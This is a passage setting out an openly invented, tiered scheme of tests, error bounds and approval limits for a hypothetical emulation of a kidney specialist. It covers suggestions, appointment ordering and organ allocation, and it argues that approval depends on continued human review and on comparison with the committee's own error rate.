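Linssen and Koene have called for legal and ethical standards for emulations, including a minimum set of tests. The scheme below, including its thresholds, is invented to illustrate how such standards might work. It concerns a hypothetical emulation of an experienced kidney specialist who is alive and willing to answer test questions. A serious error is a choice by the emulation that she would firmly reject.

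| | Suggesting | Deciding reversibly | Deciding irreversibly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Raise points that the transplant committee may have missed | Set the order of routine appointments, which staff review every week | Choose which patient receives a donated kidney |
| Required evidence | 29 held-out cases with no serious error; points that the committee finds useful | 299 held-out cases with no serious error; a closer match to her than another specialist's emulation achieves; a check for unfair treatment of any group | 2,995 held-out cases with no serious error for each type of patient; matching responses to new arguments and disturbances; the same fairness check; a two-year trial in which the committee still decides |
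| Stated uncertainty | Up to 1 suggestion in 10 may be seriously wrong | Up to 1 decision in 100 may be seriously wrong | Up to 1 decision in 1,000 may be seriously wrong, with a warning that real cases may differ from the tests |
| Permitted range | Adult patients whose full files the committee has read | Routine appointments for adults; staff handle urgent cases | Tested types of patient only; the committee handles close calls and new treatments |
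| Approval ends | After a year, after a software change, or if the committee stops checking the suggestions | After six months, after a software change, if staff stop reviewing, or if they find more than 1 serious error in 100 decisions | After three months, after one serious error, or after any change in the software, the specialist's views or the allocation rules |

The error rates are 95% upper bounds, calculated as for the behavioural tests. They assume that the test cases resemble the real ones.

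If the hospital made 2,000 appointment decisions a year, a rate of 1 in 100 would mean 20 serious errors. That may be tolerable while staff review the list every week and can move a patient up. If they stopped reviewing it, nobody would correct the errors in time, and the decisions would no longer be reversible in practice. The approval therefore depends on staff reviewing and correcting the list as well as on the emulation's accuracy.

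At 200 kidneys a year, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean one serious error every five years. To demonstrate that rate for four types of patient, the specialist would have to judge almost 12,000 cases. At five minutes each, this would take about 1,000 hours, and her views might change before she finished. The two-year trial would add only 400 real cases. Even if the emulation made no serious errors in them, they would support a rate no better than about 1 in 130. The claim of 1 in 1,000 would therefore depend mostly on imaginary or past cases.

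A threshold can also be too strict. If the committee made a serious error in 1 case in 50 and the emulation in 1 in 200, refusing to use the emulation would harm patients. The hospital should measure the committee's errors the same way it measures the emulation's before it sets a limit for the emulation.

The hospital could avoid most of the testing by letting the emulation recommend a patient and leaving the choice to the committee. But a committee that accepts every recommendation has handed the decision to the emulation without the evidence to justify it. The hospital could check for this in practice sessions by occasionally inserting a clearly wrong recommendation and seeing whether the committee rejects it.
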